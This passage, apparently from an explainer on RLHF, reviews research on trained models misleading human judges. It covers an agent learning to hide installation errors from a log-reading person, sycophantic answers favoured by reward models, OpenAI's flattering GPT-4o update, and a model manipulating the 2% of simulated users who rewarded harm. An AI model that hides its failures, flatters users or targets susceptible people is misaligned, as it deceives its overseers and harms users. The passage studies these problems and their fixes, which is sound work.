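Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a critic that knew the correct answers. The models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, though, this critic rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation, and the judges often found the explanations unconvincing.

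### Could the models have known the answers?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may explain much of this result. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. For most questions, the model couldn't have found the answer in the part that was left. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

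Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model, but gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. This time, true accuracy rose with the reward. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore greatly reduced accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step also contributed to the improvement.

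The team behind the critique didn't repeat the study with human judges or retest the task-specific reward model. In programming, the code had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the team would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. In a reply published alongside the critique, the original team says that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it.

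The reading result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, and better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to tell what is true. The programming result is stronger evidence, but its reward came from a program that imitated human checking.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the problem mathematically. In their theory, the agent sees everything, while the person sees only part of it and has to guess the rest. The person's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with the reward they believe each clip earned:

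apparent reward = Σ (belief that these events happened) × (their true reward)

The sum covers all the events that could have produced what the person saw. The comparisons now reveal differences in apparent reward, so collecting more would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

In their simplest example, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can install it normally, skip the installation, or install it in a way that keeps any error out of the log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. If the log is empty, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

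| Agent's choice | True average | Apparent average, trusting person | Apparent average, suspicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The trusting person believes an empty log hides a failure 10% of the time, and the suspicious person believes it does 90% of the time. Training on the trusting person's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, installing normally looks best only to a person whose estimate is above 80%.

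Too much suspicion can cause a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the person assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

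When no policy both earns the most real reward and looks best to the people judging it, the trained policy must have at least one of two problems. It makes people overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would, or it gives up real reward so that people underestimate it less. The proof of this assumes that feedback is unlimited and that chance plays no part in what the person sees.

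### Flattery learned from approval

People may also approve a wrong answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

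Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that accept a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that accepted the mistake had the higher average score.

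They then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Picking from more answers made the chosen one agree with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore train an agent to answer most questions truthfully and the rest falsely.

Training can make a language model agree less even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten agreeing answers, and people compare each with the same correction. They prefer nine of the answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is much worse, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall. But their Bradley–Terry scores are 0.41 higher than the correction's for the nine answers and 4.6 lower for the tenth, so their average score is about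 0.09 lower. Gentle training would make the model agree slightly less. Harder training could reverse this, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, and those nine all score higher than the correction.

### Users who liked the flattering version

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

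More approval from test users would not have revealed the problem, because approval was part of the problem. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once and thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings did by themselves. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

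*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all rated by users between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion. Users gave a thumbs-up to all three kinds more often than to the average conversation.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. The classifier identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. But someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to mark down the conversation that caused it.

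These figures don't show that users would have disliked a better answer, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody saw an alternative. A reward model also favored distorting replies less than the raw ratings would suggest. *Who's in Charge?* describes a test in which a standard reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prompts designed to elicit such replies. Picking from more answers didn't make distorting replies much more or less common.

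The average rating can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to behave harmfully towards users who rewarded such behaviour, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to treat the rest normally. Feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this because the model had learned to respond differently to different people.

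Flattery remains a problem in current models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 simulated conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user, but when told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. An AI judge scored the conversations. The test doesn't show how much of the flattery came from training on approval.

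### Time, tools and corrected rewards

More time would probably help judges who have three minutes for a passage that takes fifteen to read, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much. Tools help only if judges use them to check what might be wrong. The programming judges' error rate rose by 14 points even though they could run the code.

AI assistance has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some settings but led to subtler forms of it in others. Researchers have also had AI systems break tasks into parts, write tests, criticise answers and debate one another, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of these studies didn't check whether such help works on errors that look convincing.

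Another approach is to correct the reward instead of changing the judges. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before training. In this section's opening example, with one wrong answer and one correct one, the penalty would be 0.85, which cancels the wrong answer's lead and keeps that answer at 10%.

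The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs in the training examples are false. It also needs software that can recognise agreement, even when it is only implied. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery.

Lang and colleagues tried giving the learner information about what the person could see and what they would believe as a result. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, people with quite different goals would have given the same feedback, so the learner couldn't determine which goal was right. The learner also had an exact description of the simulated person's beliefs, which nobody has for a real judge.

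According to Pulipaka and colleagues, no change to training has yet been shown to reliably fix sycophancy, and models can become sycophantic even when researchers have carefully filtered their training data.

### When there is no answer key

A critic that knows the truth can exist only where someone can check the answer. A letter of condolence or a graceful backflip has no correct answer to check against, so human judgment defines the standard, and a preference shared by nearly everyone may simply be what people want. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A proof checker that favours false proofs is faulty, but a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect its raters' preferences.

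Even so, a person's first reaction need not set the standard. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the answer key came from three to five people per question, who had no time limit, so the critic that "knew the truth" was a group of slower human judges. Similarly, some Claude users later regretted messages they had been happy to send. After its failed update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is still human approval, but it might catch some of these mistakes.

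Many requests contain both kinds of question. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. The shape of the earth doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but people have to judge whether the reply is kind. *FIGS* scores accuracy and kindness separately, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. *FIGS* tests only finished models, but developers could split the training reward the same way, using a factual critic for the claim and human judges for the tone.
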